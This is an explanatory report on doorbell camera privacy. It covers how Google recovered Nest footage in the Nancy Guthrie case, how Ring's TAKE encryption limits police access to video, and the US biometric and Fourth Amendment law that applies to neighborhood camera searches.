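Google's engineers spent several days recovering the video from leftover data on the company's servers. Neither Google nor the FBI has fully explained where the data was or why it still existed. Guthrie's doorbell was a Google Nest, so the recovery revealed nothing directly about Ring's systems. But the FBI released the video two days after Ring's Super Bowl ad, and the recovery showed that a camera company may be able to retrieve footage that its customer cannot.

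### From the disappearance to the video

Nancy Guthrie is the mother of Savannah Guthrie, a host of NBC's *Today* show. A relative dropped her off at her home near Tucson, Arizona, on January 31, 2026, and authorities believe someone abducted her early the next morning. She left behind her phone and critical medications, according to CNN's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

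Guthrie's doorbell camera disconnected at 1:47 a.m. on February 1, and software detected a person at 2:12 a.m., according to Mediaite's *Nancy Guthrie Suspect Video Obtained With Help From Google*. Someone had removed the camera. Chris Nanos, the Pima County sheriff, said there was no video because Guthrie had no subscription. According to NPR's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage*, he believed the data had been overwritten but added, "We're not done with that."

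On February 10 the FBI released images and video of a masked, armed person at the front door. The person taps the camera and eventually covers the lens with foliage (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*). Within about a week the video had brought in nearly 5,000 tips, according to Nanos in *Google trying to recover footage from Nancy Guthrie's home cameras* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of a NewsNation report. Authorities also said that week that they had cleared Guthrie's family as suspects.

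The case was still unsolved in late November. *Nancy Guthrie* (Wong, 2026) reported on November 28 that Guthrie had been missing for 300 days and that a $1 million reward was still available. At the start of that month, authorities had not named a main suspect or person of interest, according to CNN. Investigators had recently traveled to Florida to meet scientists about the DNA evidence.

### What does a Nest doorbell store without a subscription?

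Most video doorbells only stream live video unless the owner pays for cloud storage or saves recordings at home, for instance on a memory card. Tuohy (2026) explains in *Why 'deleted' doesn't mean gone* that Nest cameras can send clips to Google's servers even if the owner pays nothing. Clips of up to five minutes stay available for three hours on older models, and 10-second clips stay available for six hours on the newest.

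Officials have not said which model Guthrie had. Tuohy assumes it was an older one, since the latest Nest doorbell had gone on sale only the previous October. TechRadar's *How did authorities retrieve seemingly 'inaccessible' video doorbell cam footage* reports that the family discovered she was missing about nine hours after the disconnection. By then it was nearly 11 a.m., and a clip from 1:47 a.m. would have disappeared from the app on either model, by about 4:47 on an older camera or 7:47 on a new one.

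Reporters also wondered how a disconnected camera could have filmed anyone. The footage shows someone tampering with a camera that is still attached to the house, so the doorbell probably recorded and uploaded the video just before losing its connection. That doesn't explain the detection at 2:12, 25 minutes later. Police did not answer questions about what they meant by "disconnected," according to *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026).

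### Why can deleted video survive?

A storage system holds data and an index of where each file's pieces are. When a program deletes a file, it often removes only the index entry and marks the space as free. The index no longer shows where the data is, but the data stays there until the system reuses the space.

Companies do this because wiping every file immediately takes extra work and makes no visible difference to the user. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos called it "a very lazy deletion mechanism" in CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*. He said the files of a customer without a subscription might survive for days. But Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics program at George Mason University, told NPR that the old data is permanently lost once new data overwrites it.

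A large cloud service also makes more copies than a home computer. One program might compress a video and another might convert it for display, and each can leave data behind. Adam Malone, a former FBI agent who works for the security firm Kroll, described these steps in Gold and Stelter's *How Google played a key role in recovering the video*. Removing a clip from the customer's history does not necessarily delete all of the leftover data at the same time.

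The same complexity makes leftover video hard to find. Nick Barreiro, a forensic video analyst with no direct knowledge of Google's systems, told Tuohy that Google probably spreads a video's fragments across many servers. Without the index, engineers have to search for them manually. Barreiro has found video fragments on hard drives that were months or even years old.

### What have the FBI and Google said?

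FBI Director Kash Patel announced on February 10 that investigators had recovered the video "from residual data located in backend systems," meaning data left over in the servers and software that customers don't see. The phrase could describe a deleted file that nothing had overwritten, or a temporary copy that Google had not yet deleted.

Patel was more specific in July, saying that the FBI and Google had recovered cached video, a temporary copy that was never intended for long-term storage and was close to deletion, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie video may have been erased after FBI kept out*. This fits Malone's suggestion that the clip was waiting in a queue for deletion. If so, the engineers may not have needed to piece together a deleted file.

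Google has disclosed much less. It confirmed that it was assisting the investigation but told CBS News that it could not share further details. It did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about how it extracted the footage, and it did not reply to several emails from TechRadar's reporter.

Outside experts have guessed at how the video survived. Patrick Jackson, the chief technology officer of the privacy company Disconnect, suggested that Google's servers might keep a clip longer if the camera detects tampering and then goes offline. Google had never announced such a policy, and a clip it had saved on purpose should have been much easier to find. Gold and Stelter's source, who was familiar with the investigation, said the work was so complex that investigators didn't know whether it would succeed. TechRadar suggested that an old Nest system might have kept storing video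 after Google merged Nest's accounts with its own. Nobody has produced evidence for either explanation.

Google also tried to recover video from other cameras at the house. Nanos said in mid-February that the company had told investigators, "We don't think we can get anything, but we'll try." He compared the work to peeling layers of paint, where a careless step could destroy the image underneath. The attempt appears to have failed, since Patel said in July that any further footage was lost before the FBI became involved.

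Patel blames the sheriff for that loss. Barr and Katersky (2026), *Kash Patel says FBI 'kept out' out of Nancy Guthrie investigation*, reports that in May he said the sheriff's department had "kept out" the FBI for the first four days, but the department denies any delay. Tom's Guide's *How did the FBI get Nancy Guthrie's Google Nest camera footage* quotes a February 10 FBI statement that both agencies had been working with companies to recover footage "over the last eight days." Eight days earlier was February 2, the day after Guthrie disappeared, so the statement fits the sheriff's version better.

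### What legal process did investigators use?

Investigators sent Google a search warrant for the Nest cameras at the house in the week before the FBI released the video, according to Gold and Stelter's source. Patel also referred to "lawful searches" but gave no details.

Michelle Dahl, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Riddle and Liedtke that legal loopholes can let a camera company give police footage without a warrant or the owner's consent. If CNN's source is right, police used a warrant in this case instead.

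A warrant can cover any data the company still has, including data the customer cannot open. Nanos's first statement treated the video available to the customer as all the video the company had. Guthrie's lack of a subscription limited what she could watch in the app, but it did not prove that Google had no video from her camera.

Technical work probably explains more of the delay than the legal process or a decision by the FBI to withhold the images. Barreiro thought it unlikely that Google's lawyers had fought over the wording of court orders in such a prominent case. Joseph Giacalone, a retired New York police sergeant, suspected that the FBI had held the images back while it tried to identify the person, but an FBI official said the bureau published them within hours of getting them.

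### Why did a Google case enter the argument about Ring?

The timing linked the Guthrie case to Ring's Super Bowl ad. On the day the FBI released the video, Fox Business hosts asked Siminoff about both. Pogue counts the Nest controversy among seven causes of Ring's crisis. *Google's breakthrough in the Nancy Guthrie case is raising uncomfortable questions* (Lutz, 2026) moves from Google's recovery of the video to Ring's history with the police. Patel later mistakenly called Guthrie's camera a Ring.

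The case also undercut the kind of reassurance Ring was giving that week, when Siminoff defended Search Party by saying that customers control their own video. Guthrie's family could not have opened the clip in her app, yet Google could still produce it. Lutz quotes one person on X who was glad for the investigation but uneasy that Google seemed to record everything and "I just don't have access unless I pay."

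The Guthrie search is only partly comparable to Search Party. Google spent days looking for video from one house, reportedly under a warrant, because a woman was missing, whereas Search Party routinely checks clips from many homes without a warrant. Search Party also needs recordings that software can open immediately, so scattered fragments of video like Guthrie's would be of little use to it. The Guthrie case is much better evidence of how long companies keep video than of what they can search across a neighborhood.

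### Was the recovery good news or a warning?

Dahl said at the time that she was glad of any information that could help find Guthrie, but that people should "absolutely be alarmed" about the implications for privacy.

The recovery is easy to defend because it gave police, who had no video of a suspected abduction, clear pictures of a masked person at the door. Few people would want Google to withhold those pictures to protect the missing woman's privacy. The video has not solved the case, but it led thousands of people to call in tips.

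In March, Siminoff, who sells cameras, told Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez that police might already have found out what happened if Guthrie's home had had more of them. This is not a strong argument, because the house already had several cameras and investigators could not get their footage. A subscription might have helped more than another camera. Siminoff's point is stronger for the surrounding streets, where he told Pogue that the houses are far apart and few cameras face the road. That limited the use of Ring's Community Requests, although Siminoff said Ring's network had provided video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away.

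One concern is that this exceptional recovery could become routine. Jackson expects other police departments to see it as a new source of footage and to send Google many more requests. Barreiro disagrees, calling the effort "absolutely not something Google would do in a typical case." He is probably right about this recovery, which took engineers days, but the next one could take much less work if they now know where to look.

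The risk falls somewhat with time. If Patel is right that the clip was close to deletion, police would have to request a deleted clip within days, while it may still exist. A clip from last year is much more likely to be gone. Customers can't be sure, because Google does not publish how long raw camera data stays on its servers, according to Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026).

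Google's published statements are inconsistent. On its help page for Nest cameras, Google tells owners that deleted video history cannot be recovered and adds, "We do not keep backups." But according to Android Authority's summary of Nest's privacy FAQ, deleted data may remain in backups. Google may mean only that customers cannot recover the video, but an owner deciding whether to delete something embarrassing would reasonably think that nobody can. Google could fix this by publishing the longest time that any copy of a deleted video can remain.

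### Could police recover deleted Ring video in the same way?

In his Fox Business interview, Siminoff said that if a customer deletes a recording or has no subscription, "We do not have it stored," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ring founder addresses FBI recovery of doorbell footage* (2026). He also told Pogue that a script overwrites deleted videos instantly. If so, the lazy deletion that Stamos described would not apply to Ring.

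The evidence for this is the company's own word. Siminoff said he knew it because "I built the systems with my team," which makes him well informed, but he was away from Ring for more than a year before he returned in 2025. Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels told Tuohy that customers had asked for help getting deleted footage back, "But it's gone." Her account shows that Ring doesn't restore video for customers who ask, but it doesn't rule out that engineers with a warrant and several days to search could find some. Google's help page also tells customers that deleted video can't be recovered.

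His claim about customers without subscriptions is easier to believe. Ring has no obvious reason to save their clips, whereas Nest uploads its non-subscribers' clips to provide a free video history. Live video still passes through Ring's servers and could leave temporary copies there, but there should be far less to find than on Nest's.

Instant overwriting is a stronger claim because Ring would have to overwrite every copy of a video, including previews and any temporary files that its AI features create. When told to overwrite a file, many modern storage systems write the new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place for a while. Ring could have designed its system to avoid these problems, or it could destroy an encryption key to make leftover data unreadable, but Siminoff did not describe how the script works.

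Ring's FTC settlement gives it a reason to be careful about such statements, but neither Siminoff nor Daniels cited an outside assessment that tested deletion. An independent examiner could test it by recording clips on test accounts, deleting them, and searching Ring's storage, caches and backups with help from Ring's engineers.

If the claim is true, a Ring doorbell without a subscription would have left the FBI with no video of the person at Guthrie's door. Siminoff did not dwell on this drawback. In the same interview, he said he was happy that investigators had recovered the Guthrie video, and he offered Ring's inability to do the same as a reassurance.

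## Can encryption keep Ring and the police out of the footage?

End-to-end encryption prevents Ring from unlocking a video, so it doesn't much matter whether a deleted copy survives on its servers. But owners who use it lose many features. TAKE, the scheme Ring announced in August 2026, keeps those features by letting Ring unlock each recording for 24 hours. Neither method protects a clip once its owner has shared it.

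### Who holds the key?

Encryption scrambles a video so that only someone with the right key can watch it. With ordinary cloud encryption, Ring's default for years, the company can also unlock the video, for its own use or for police with a search warrant.

Ring has offered end-to-end encryption, which leaves the keys only on the owner's devices, as an option since 2021.

| | Ordinary cloud encryption | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
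|---|---|---|---|
| When Ring can unlock a video | As long as it stores it | For 24 hours, or when the owner's app lends it a key | Never |
| AI in Ring's cloud | Yes | Yes, though older video needs a key from the app | No |
| What Ring gives police with a warrant | Readable video | Account information and locked video files, according to Ring | Account information and locked video files |
| If the owner loses a phone | Sign in on a new one | Sign in and recover the keys | Sign in and recover the keys, with one fewer method |

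Changing the encryption mode affects only new recordings, so Ring can still open video recorded earlier under the default mode. Ring stores recordings for at most 180 days, so the last of that video should be gone about six months after the change.

### What do owners lose with end-to-end encryption?

Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, a help page for the version it has now replaced, lists more than 20 lost features. They include:

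- shared access for relatives and housemates
- links for sharing videos
- person detection, Familiar Faces, Video Search and written descriptions of clips
- round-the-clock recording and Pre-Roll
- previews in alerts, and viewing on an Amazon Echo Show or Fire TV

The new version restores some of these. Live view, playback, video sharing and round-the-clock recording work, but shared access, Video Search, video descriptions and other features that rely on Ring's cloud do not. TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* (2026) adds that clips recorded this way fail Ring Verify, a tool that checks whether anyone has altered a downloaded video. This could be inconvenient for an owner who wants to use a clip as evidence.

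In January 2026 EFF started a campaign called "Encrypt It Already," which pressed Ring and five other technology companies to improve their encryption. One complaint was that turning on Ring's end-to-end encryption took 16 steps, according to CyberInsider's *Encrypt It Already campaign demands strong E2EE across popular platforms*. The Mozilla Foundation thought most people would never know the option existed.

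### Why does AI search need readable video?

Good encryption removes the patterns an AI model uses to recognize images. Once encrypted, two nearly identical pictures of the same dog have no visible resemblance, even under the same key, because Ring adds a different starting value to each frame. An embedding of the encrypted data would contain no information about the dog's ears or coat, so it would be useless for comparison with a photo of the missing dog.

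Computers can do some calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but much more slowly than on unencrypted data. Ring's design decrypts the video instead. The company could also run the model on the camera or the owner's phone, where the video is already readable, but many installed cameras are old and Siminoff prefers to run AI in the cloud.

### How does TAKE work?

Amazon announced TAKE on August 26, 2026, and the technical details are in a white paper from the same day, Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). In outline, the process is:

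1. The owner's app creates a group for each camera. The members are the camera, the owner's devices and a "cloud member" that represents Ring's servers. Ring cannot add itself to the group, because only the owner's apps and browsers have permission to do that.
2. The group's members generate a new key every five minutes, or 288 a day. A newer camera uses the current key to scramble the video before sending it. Older cameras can't do this, so Ring applies the extra encryption when their video reaches its servers.
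3. Ring manages its copy of the keys in an enclave, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that staff cannot log in to. For 24 hours, the enclave can release keys to the services behind features active on the account, such as alerts and Video Search. Each service unlocks the video, analyzes it and erases the key from its memory.
4. As each key reaches 24 hours old, Ring overwrites the secret it would need to recreate that key. It replaces the secret with the output of a one-way function, a calculation that computers can do easily but cannot practically reverse. Ring keeps no backups of this database.
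5. The scrambled video stays on Ring's servers, and the owner's devices keep their keys. When the owner plays an old clip or uses a feature that needs one, the app lends Ring the necessary keys, which Ring discards when it has finished.

So Ring destroys its key to the video rather than the video itself. This is easier to do thoroughly because a key is tiny, and destroying it also makes any forgotten copy of the encrypted video unreadable.

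Under TAKE, Ring has a copy of the key to a recording for the first 24 hours. Amazon compares TAKE to house keys, pointing out that "the company that made your lock doesn't keep a copy," but the comparison fits only recordings that are more than a day old.

Ring began rolling out TAKE in phases in September and notifies customers when they can enroll. TAKE will become the default only once the rollout is complete, and PPC Land's *Ring drops its copy of video keys as TAKE becomes default* (2026) noted that Amazon gave no date for that. Ring does not appear to have published how many customers have TAKE. It can still open everything it stores for owners who haven't yet moved to TAKE or turned on end-to-end encryption.

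### Do Search Party and Familiar Faces still work?

Both features probably work under TAKE, but the white paper names neither. Amazon promises the "full Ring experience and suite of features," and Ring's privacy page advertises Familiar Faces alongside the new encryption. Both features analyze video in the cloud, which TAKE allows during the first 24 hours. But some features may be missing at first because Ring is adding full compatibility during the rollout. Ring tells customers to check its help pages when they are invited to enroll.

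TAKE could also limit how far back a Search Party can look. Suppose a dog runs past a camera on Monday morning and the dog's owner doesn't report it missing until Wednesday. By then Ring has deleted its keys to Monday's video. It can't get them back from the camera owner's phone, because the app sends keys only after a deliberate action by the camera owner, not in response to a neighbor's post.

Ring could get around this limit by analyzing every dog on the first day and keeping the embeddings. It may already do something similar for Video Search, which covers up to 180 days of recordings. The white paper explains in detail how Ring deletes keys, but not how long Ring keeps the results of its analysis. If Ring kept a searchable index of what its cameras had recorded, deleting the keys would not make that index unreadable.

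With end-to-end encryption, Ring cannot decrypt the video to look for dogs or faces, so a camera in this mode almost certainly cannot take part in a neighbor's search, whatever its Search Party setting.

### What would police get after two hours, or three days?

Suppose a doorbell films a passing car at noon on Monday, and police serve Ring with a valid search warrant for the clip either at 2 p.m. that day or at noon on Thursday.

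Under ordinary cloud encryption, Ring can unlock the clip and hand it over on either day, as long as the owner has a subscription and hasn't deleted it. Under end-to-end encryption, Ring can provide only a scrambled file on either day.

Under TAKE, Ring lost its ability to open the clip at around noon on Tuesday, so it can respond to Thursday's warrant with only the scrambled file and account information such as the owner's name and address.

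Monday's warrant is a harder case because Ring's copy of the key still has about 22 hours left at 2 p.m. But Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* say the company has no access to videos protected by TAKE, and they make no exception for the first day. Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police* quotes a spokesperson telling The Verge that Ring "will only be able to provide" non-video information and encrypted files.

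Saying that Ring is not able to give police readable video is too strong for the first 24 hours, when its servers routinely unlock new video to run its features. Ring describes a system that gives staff no way to use the decryption keys to answer a warrant. That is a real obstacle, but Ring's engineers designed it and could presumably build a way around it if the company decided to or a court ordered it. Until someone tests this, the safest reading is that Ring intends to refuse requests for readable video during the first 24 hours and has no way to provide it afterward.

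Asking Ring to preserve the clip would probably not help police either. Ring could keep the encrypted file for 90 days, but the white paper describes no way to stop the key from expiring. After a day, Ring also could not read leftover video of the kind Google recovered in the Guthrie case.

An encrypted file could still be useful to police. Ring's privacy page mentions providing only non-video information, but a spokesperson confirmed to Gizmodo that the company would also provide encrypted files (*Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*). Police who later got the keys from the owner's phone might be able to open their copy, even if the owner had since deleted the clip from Ring.

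Police can also go straight to the owner. Before TAKE existed, EFF argued that with Ring's end-to-end encryption, police would have to bring the owner a warrant instead of getting the video from Amazon behind the owner's back. Police can still obtain the video this way, but the owner learns of the demand and has a chance to challenge it.

This can hinder police in emergencies. If they want hour-old video of a kidnapped child and the camera's owner is on a plane, they would get only a scrambled file under Ring's guidelines as written. Ring still reserves the right to respond to emergencies with "information" but doesn't explain whether that could include a TAKE video from the past day.

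### What if the owner loses a phone?

Under ordinary cloud encryption, the owner can watch the videos on a new phone after signing in. With TAKE or end-to-end encryption, the new phone also needs the keys.

It can get them through an iCloud or Google backup, approval from another of the owner's devices, a passkey, or a 12-word passphrase that the app generates at enrollment. TAKE adds a fifth method, in which the owner stands near one of their cameras and the app collects a recovery key over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. This method is on by default for compatible cameras, but owners can disable it. Some methods won't be available until the rollout is complete.

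An owner who loses every recovery method can reset the encryption and set up each camera again, but neither the owner nor Ring can recover the old videos. If Ring could restore the keys, it could also view the videos.

### How good is TAKE?

TAKE is a clear improvement on the old default. In *Ring is throwing away its key to your videos*, Folgner (2026) writes that it "closes a door Ring left open for years," but that the protection ends when an owner shares a clip. TAKE does not cover clips that owners send to police through Community Requests, post on Neighbors, or share during a Search Party. Owners can delete the extra copy that Ring makes for a share link, but not a copy that someone has already downloaded.

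Fight for the Future called TAKE a victory but still advised owners to turn off their cameras for Halloween. It objects to the 24-hour window, when it expects that police can still request footage, hackers can reach recent videos and Ring employees will have access. The group wants end-to-end encryption to be the default.

If TAKE works as described, the warning about employees goes too far, because employees have no ordinary way to open customers' recordings, unlike the staff in the FTC case. The warning about hackers is more persuasive. The enclave protects Ring's copy of the keys, but the services that unlock the video run outside it, so an intruder who took over one of those services might see recent footage. Ring says it is exploring ways to move them into enclaves too.

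All of this depends on Ring's own description. The white paper doesn't cite an outside audit, and independent researchers do not appear to have published a test of TAKE. Amazon owns Ring and also makes the enclave, so customers have to trust the same company for both. An audit that covered the key deletion, the analysis services and any stored embeddings would be much better evidence than more detail from Ring.

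End-to-end encryption also requires some trust. Before TAKE, the Mozilla Foundation asked whether the key ever reaches the camera. The white paper indicates that it does, since a camera needs the current five-minute key to scramble its video. Ring also writes the camera's software, and Mozilla warned that owners can block an unwanted update only by taking the camera offline. There is no evidence that Ring has used an update to get at encrypted video, but owners have to trust it not to.

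### Can owners keep the video at home?

If a camera saves video only on a memory card or a computer in the house, the manufacturer has no footage to search or hand over. Police have to ask the owner or get a warrant for the device, and the company can't add the recordings to a neighborhood search without first getting them from the house.

An owner who stores video only at home gives up the cloud backup. Someone removed Nancy Guthrie's doorbell, for example, and a memory card inside it could have disappeared too. Storing the video on a separate device indoors reduces that risk. AI features can still work, but the camera or a home computer has to run them.

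Ring offers a form of local storage called Ring Edge, but Ring's privacy page mentions it only in passing. After the Super Bowl ad, the Fulu Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for people's rights over devices they own, sought a more complete alternative. It offered $10,000 for a way to run Ring doorbells without sending video to Amazon, Bitdefender reported.

By late February 2026 the prize had grown to $17,924, according to VPNCentral's *$18K Ring Doorbell Cloud Bypass Bounty Challenges Hackers to Cut Amazon Dependency*. To win, a method had to work on models from 2021 or later, keep motion detection and night vision, and send the footage to the owner's computer. It could not involve replacing hardware, and a moderately technical person had to be able to follow the instructions in under an hour with cheap tools.

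Other owners might not be able to use a winning method. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on software and sharing tools to do it. Fulu therefore lets winners keep their work private, according to Barrientos in *A $10K Ring Hack Bounty Sparks Fight Over Amazon's Smart-Home Data Pipeline*. The foundation had already run into this problem with a $20,000 bounty for unlocking Echelon exercise equipment. 404 Media's *Developer Unlocks Newly Enshittified Echelon Exercise Bikes* reported that a developer succeeded but could not legally release the software.

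Fulu does not appear to have announced a winner for the Ring bounty as of December 2026. For now, Ring owners who want to keep the company out of their stored video can turn on end-to-end encryption if their camera supports it, or buy a different camera.

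## Which laws limit neighborhood camera searches?

US law barely restricts searching a neighborhood's cameras for a lost dog. Searching them for a person by face would be illegal in a few places unless everyone the software scanned had consented. If police ordered the face search, it would also raise constitutional questions that courts have not settled.

### Can a camera owner film the street?

Americans may generally film what they can see from a place where they have a right to be, such as their own porch. The reasoning is that people on a street have already shown their faces to everyone else there.

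The law protects people more in places where they expect to be out of sight. An owner who aimed a camera into a neighbor's bedroom could be sued for "intrusion upon seclusion," which means intruding offensively on someone's private life. Recording sound is legally riskier than recording video, because wiretap laws restrict the recording of private conversations. A doorbell could pick up two neighbors talking quietly on the next porch, and about a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded.

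A camera with software that identifies people is less like an ordinary passer-by, who usually doesn't know a stranger's name and soon forgets the face. Some legislatures therefore treat measuring a face separately from photographing it. Illinois law, for example, counts a scan of "face geometry" as a biometric identifier, but not a photograph.

Ring leaves much of the responsibility for getting consent to the camera's owner. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) points out that an owner can ask a regular babysitter for consent, but not a future courier on a timed route.

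*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and cameras. Some of the policies mentioned bystanders, but only in disclaimers that shifted responsibility to the device's owner.

### Where does Ring need consent to scan a face?

The strictest American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008. A company must notify people and get their consent before it collects their biometric data, and it must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. People can sue violators themselves, which makes BIPA "a powerful tool for plaintiffs' lawyers," according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

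Texas requires notice and consent for capturing a face scan for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, but the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. Portland, Oregon, bans private organizations from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops. It is less clear how that ban would apply to a private front door.

Ring avoids the strictest laws by not offering Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Portland or the Canadian province of Quebec, but this also supports its critics' argument. The lawsuit over Familiar Faces contends that Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and chooses not to give people elsewhere the same protection, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. The argument has legal limits, since a company may follow a strict law in one state without owing the same duty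 in another.

After the Super Bowl, EFF argued that Familiar Faces could already break some states' consent laws, but acknowledged that other states have no similar protection. Several states, including Virginia, classify biometric data as sensitive in their general privacy laws but leave enforcement to the attorney general, so a bystander can complain to the state but can't sue under those laws.

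Courts have reached different results in Illinois cases about similar technology:

- In *Wise v. Ring*, a woman who owned no Ring camera sued under BIPA in 2020, saying that Ring had collected passers-by's face data. A federal judge let the case continue in 2022 because it was too early to tell whether Ring could identify individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022). The judge did not decide whether Ring had broken the law.
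- In *Sloan v. Anker*, customers sued the maker of Eufy cameras over software that told known faces from unknown ones. Inside Class Actions (2024) reported that the court let some of the BIPA claims proceed.
- In *G.T. v. Samsung*, the BIPA claim failed. Samsung's photo app grouped pictures by face, but the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company controlled the data on their phones, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

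Ring would find it harder to use Samsung's defense, because Ring processes and stores face data in its own cloud. Ring could still argue that each camera's owner controls the library of faces, because owners turn the feature on and can delete profiles.

### What does the Familiar Faces lawsuit claim?

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring on June 1, 2026, in the federal court for western Washington. He says the Familiar Faces feature collected his face data without notice when he visited friends and relatives. He proposed a nationwide class of everyone whose face data the feature collected, plus a smaller class of Virginia residents.

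The complaint includes a demand for at least $5 million, which is a poor estimate of the harm because a proposed class action like this generally needs more than $5 million at stake to qualify for federal court. Divided among a class of one million people, $5 million would be $5 each.

According to Biometric Update, Sigwalt made six claims. Three were based on Virginia statutes covering consumer protection, computer crimes and the commercial use of a person's name or picture. The others were intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly profiting at someone else's expense. None of these laws was written for face recognition. Virginia's courts have generally not recognized intrusion upon seclusion, so the plaintiffs may need to rely on another state's law for that claim.

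Amazon declined to comment in June, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). They also argued that the plaintiffs could not use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers had not authorized.

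The first argument is hard for bystanders to answer because they can't tell which cameras use face recognition. Sigwalt can answer it more easily than most, since he can ask the friends and relatives he visited. The second argument looks stronger. If a state legislature lets only its attorney general enforce a biometric rule, a judge may hesitate to let individuals enforce much the same rule through a different legal claim.

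The case now has a different lead plaintiff. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, lists it as *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*, with the original case number and an amended complaint. The firm says Amazon keeps bystanders' data for up to six months even if nobody saves their face. According to Ring's help page, unnamed faces are kept until they have gone 30 days without being recognized. Ring's records should be able to resolve this disagreement.

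By early November the court had not certified a class or found Amazon liable, according to SmarterArticles. Google faces similar suits over its Nest cameras, and eight Virginia residents filed the first. A judge in San Jose combined three of these cases in September, and Google's response was due on December 1. The first group of plaintiffs admitted that they "cannot identify which devices scanned them," and blamed Google for building a system that made it virtually impossible to find out.

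### When does the Fourth Amendment apply?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars only unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not restrict a search that Ring runs for its own reasons, even one that covers every camera in a city. The amendment would apply if police directed the search, because courts can treat a private company as the government's agent.

Police may also look at something that a private person has already searched and brought to them, as long as they don't search further. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when only software has examined the material. Google's software flags email attachments that match known images of child abuse. One federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that police could open such a file without a warrant, though no Google employee had viewed it. Another ruled in 2021 that police needed a warrant. The same dispute could arise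 if Ring's software flagged clips of a suspect and sent them to police before anyone had watched them.

Police do not need a warrant for a clip that the owner voluntarily gives them, and the people in the video have no power to stop the owner from sharing it.

If the owner refuses, police can seek a warrant, even if the owner is not a suspect. An Ohio man, Michael Larkin, learned that Ring had given police his footage under a warrant in a drug investigation of his neighbor, according to AlterNet's *How doorbell apps are 'an ever-expanding web of surveillance'*, which cites Politico.

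The Constitution has not always protected data held by companies. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a third party, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. This "third-party doctrine" let police get the records without a warrant. Federal statutes have since added protections for stored communications.

### What might *Carpenter* mean for doorbell video?

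In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. Police had used records from phone companies to trace a robbery suspect's movements over months. The Court ruled that getting at least a week of this location data is a search, so police generally need a warrant, even though the phone companies own the records.

The Court extended this protection on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to find out from a company which phones were at a given place and time. The data covered only a few hours, whereas the data in *Carpenter* covered days or months, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The justices still ruled 6–3 that getting the data was a search.

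Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do," as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed in his dissent. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant itself was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

A search of a neighborhood's cameras resembles a geofence search because it also starts with a place and time and examines whoever was there. The summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) repeats two concerns from *Carpenter* that also fit a large camera network. Phone tracking "runs against everyone," including people police had no reason to suspect. It also lets police look back in time, as Ring's stored clips could. A person walking past a doorbell camera has made even less of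 a choice to share data than Chatrie did.

But people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, while an outdoor camera records a few seconds in view of the street. The Court in *Carpenter* also said that its ruling did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras." That sentence makes it hard to argue that police need a warrant, or the passer-by's consent, to watch one doorbell clip an owner has given them.

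The argument gets stronger as police combine more cameras. Two cases about police-operated cameras suggest how it might develop. In *United States v. Moore-Bush*, police recorded the front of a home from a utility pole, day and night, for eight months. The federal appeals judges split evenly on whether this was a search. In 2021, another appeals court ruled against a Baltimore program in which planes photographed most of the city by day and police could use the saved pictures to trace people's movements. The court considered this a search, even though each person appeared as little more than a dot.

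Neither case involved recordings that private owners chose to share from their own cameras. If 300 owners each volunteered one clip, police could use the clips to reconstruct a woman's movements for a week, revealing much more than any single clip would. Courts have not settled whether *Carpenter* would require a warrant for that reconstruction when every owner has consented. They would be more likely to require one for a week of movements than for a single walk to a bus stop.

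### What can a bystander do?

Few laws limit neighborhood camera searches in most of the United States. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so people usually can't challenge a search of someone else's property. *Carpenter* made such challenges possible for records that track a person's movements, but a bystander would first have to learn that police had the video. Bystanders usually find out only if prosecutors use it in a case.

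Outside the states with stricter laws, a camera's owner can generally refuse a bystander's request to delete a clip or face profile. Stalking and harassment laws give victims stronger options, such as seeking a protective order, but they target the owner's behavior and do little about a company that scans many people once.

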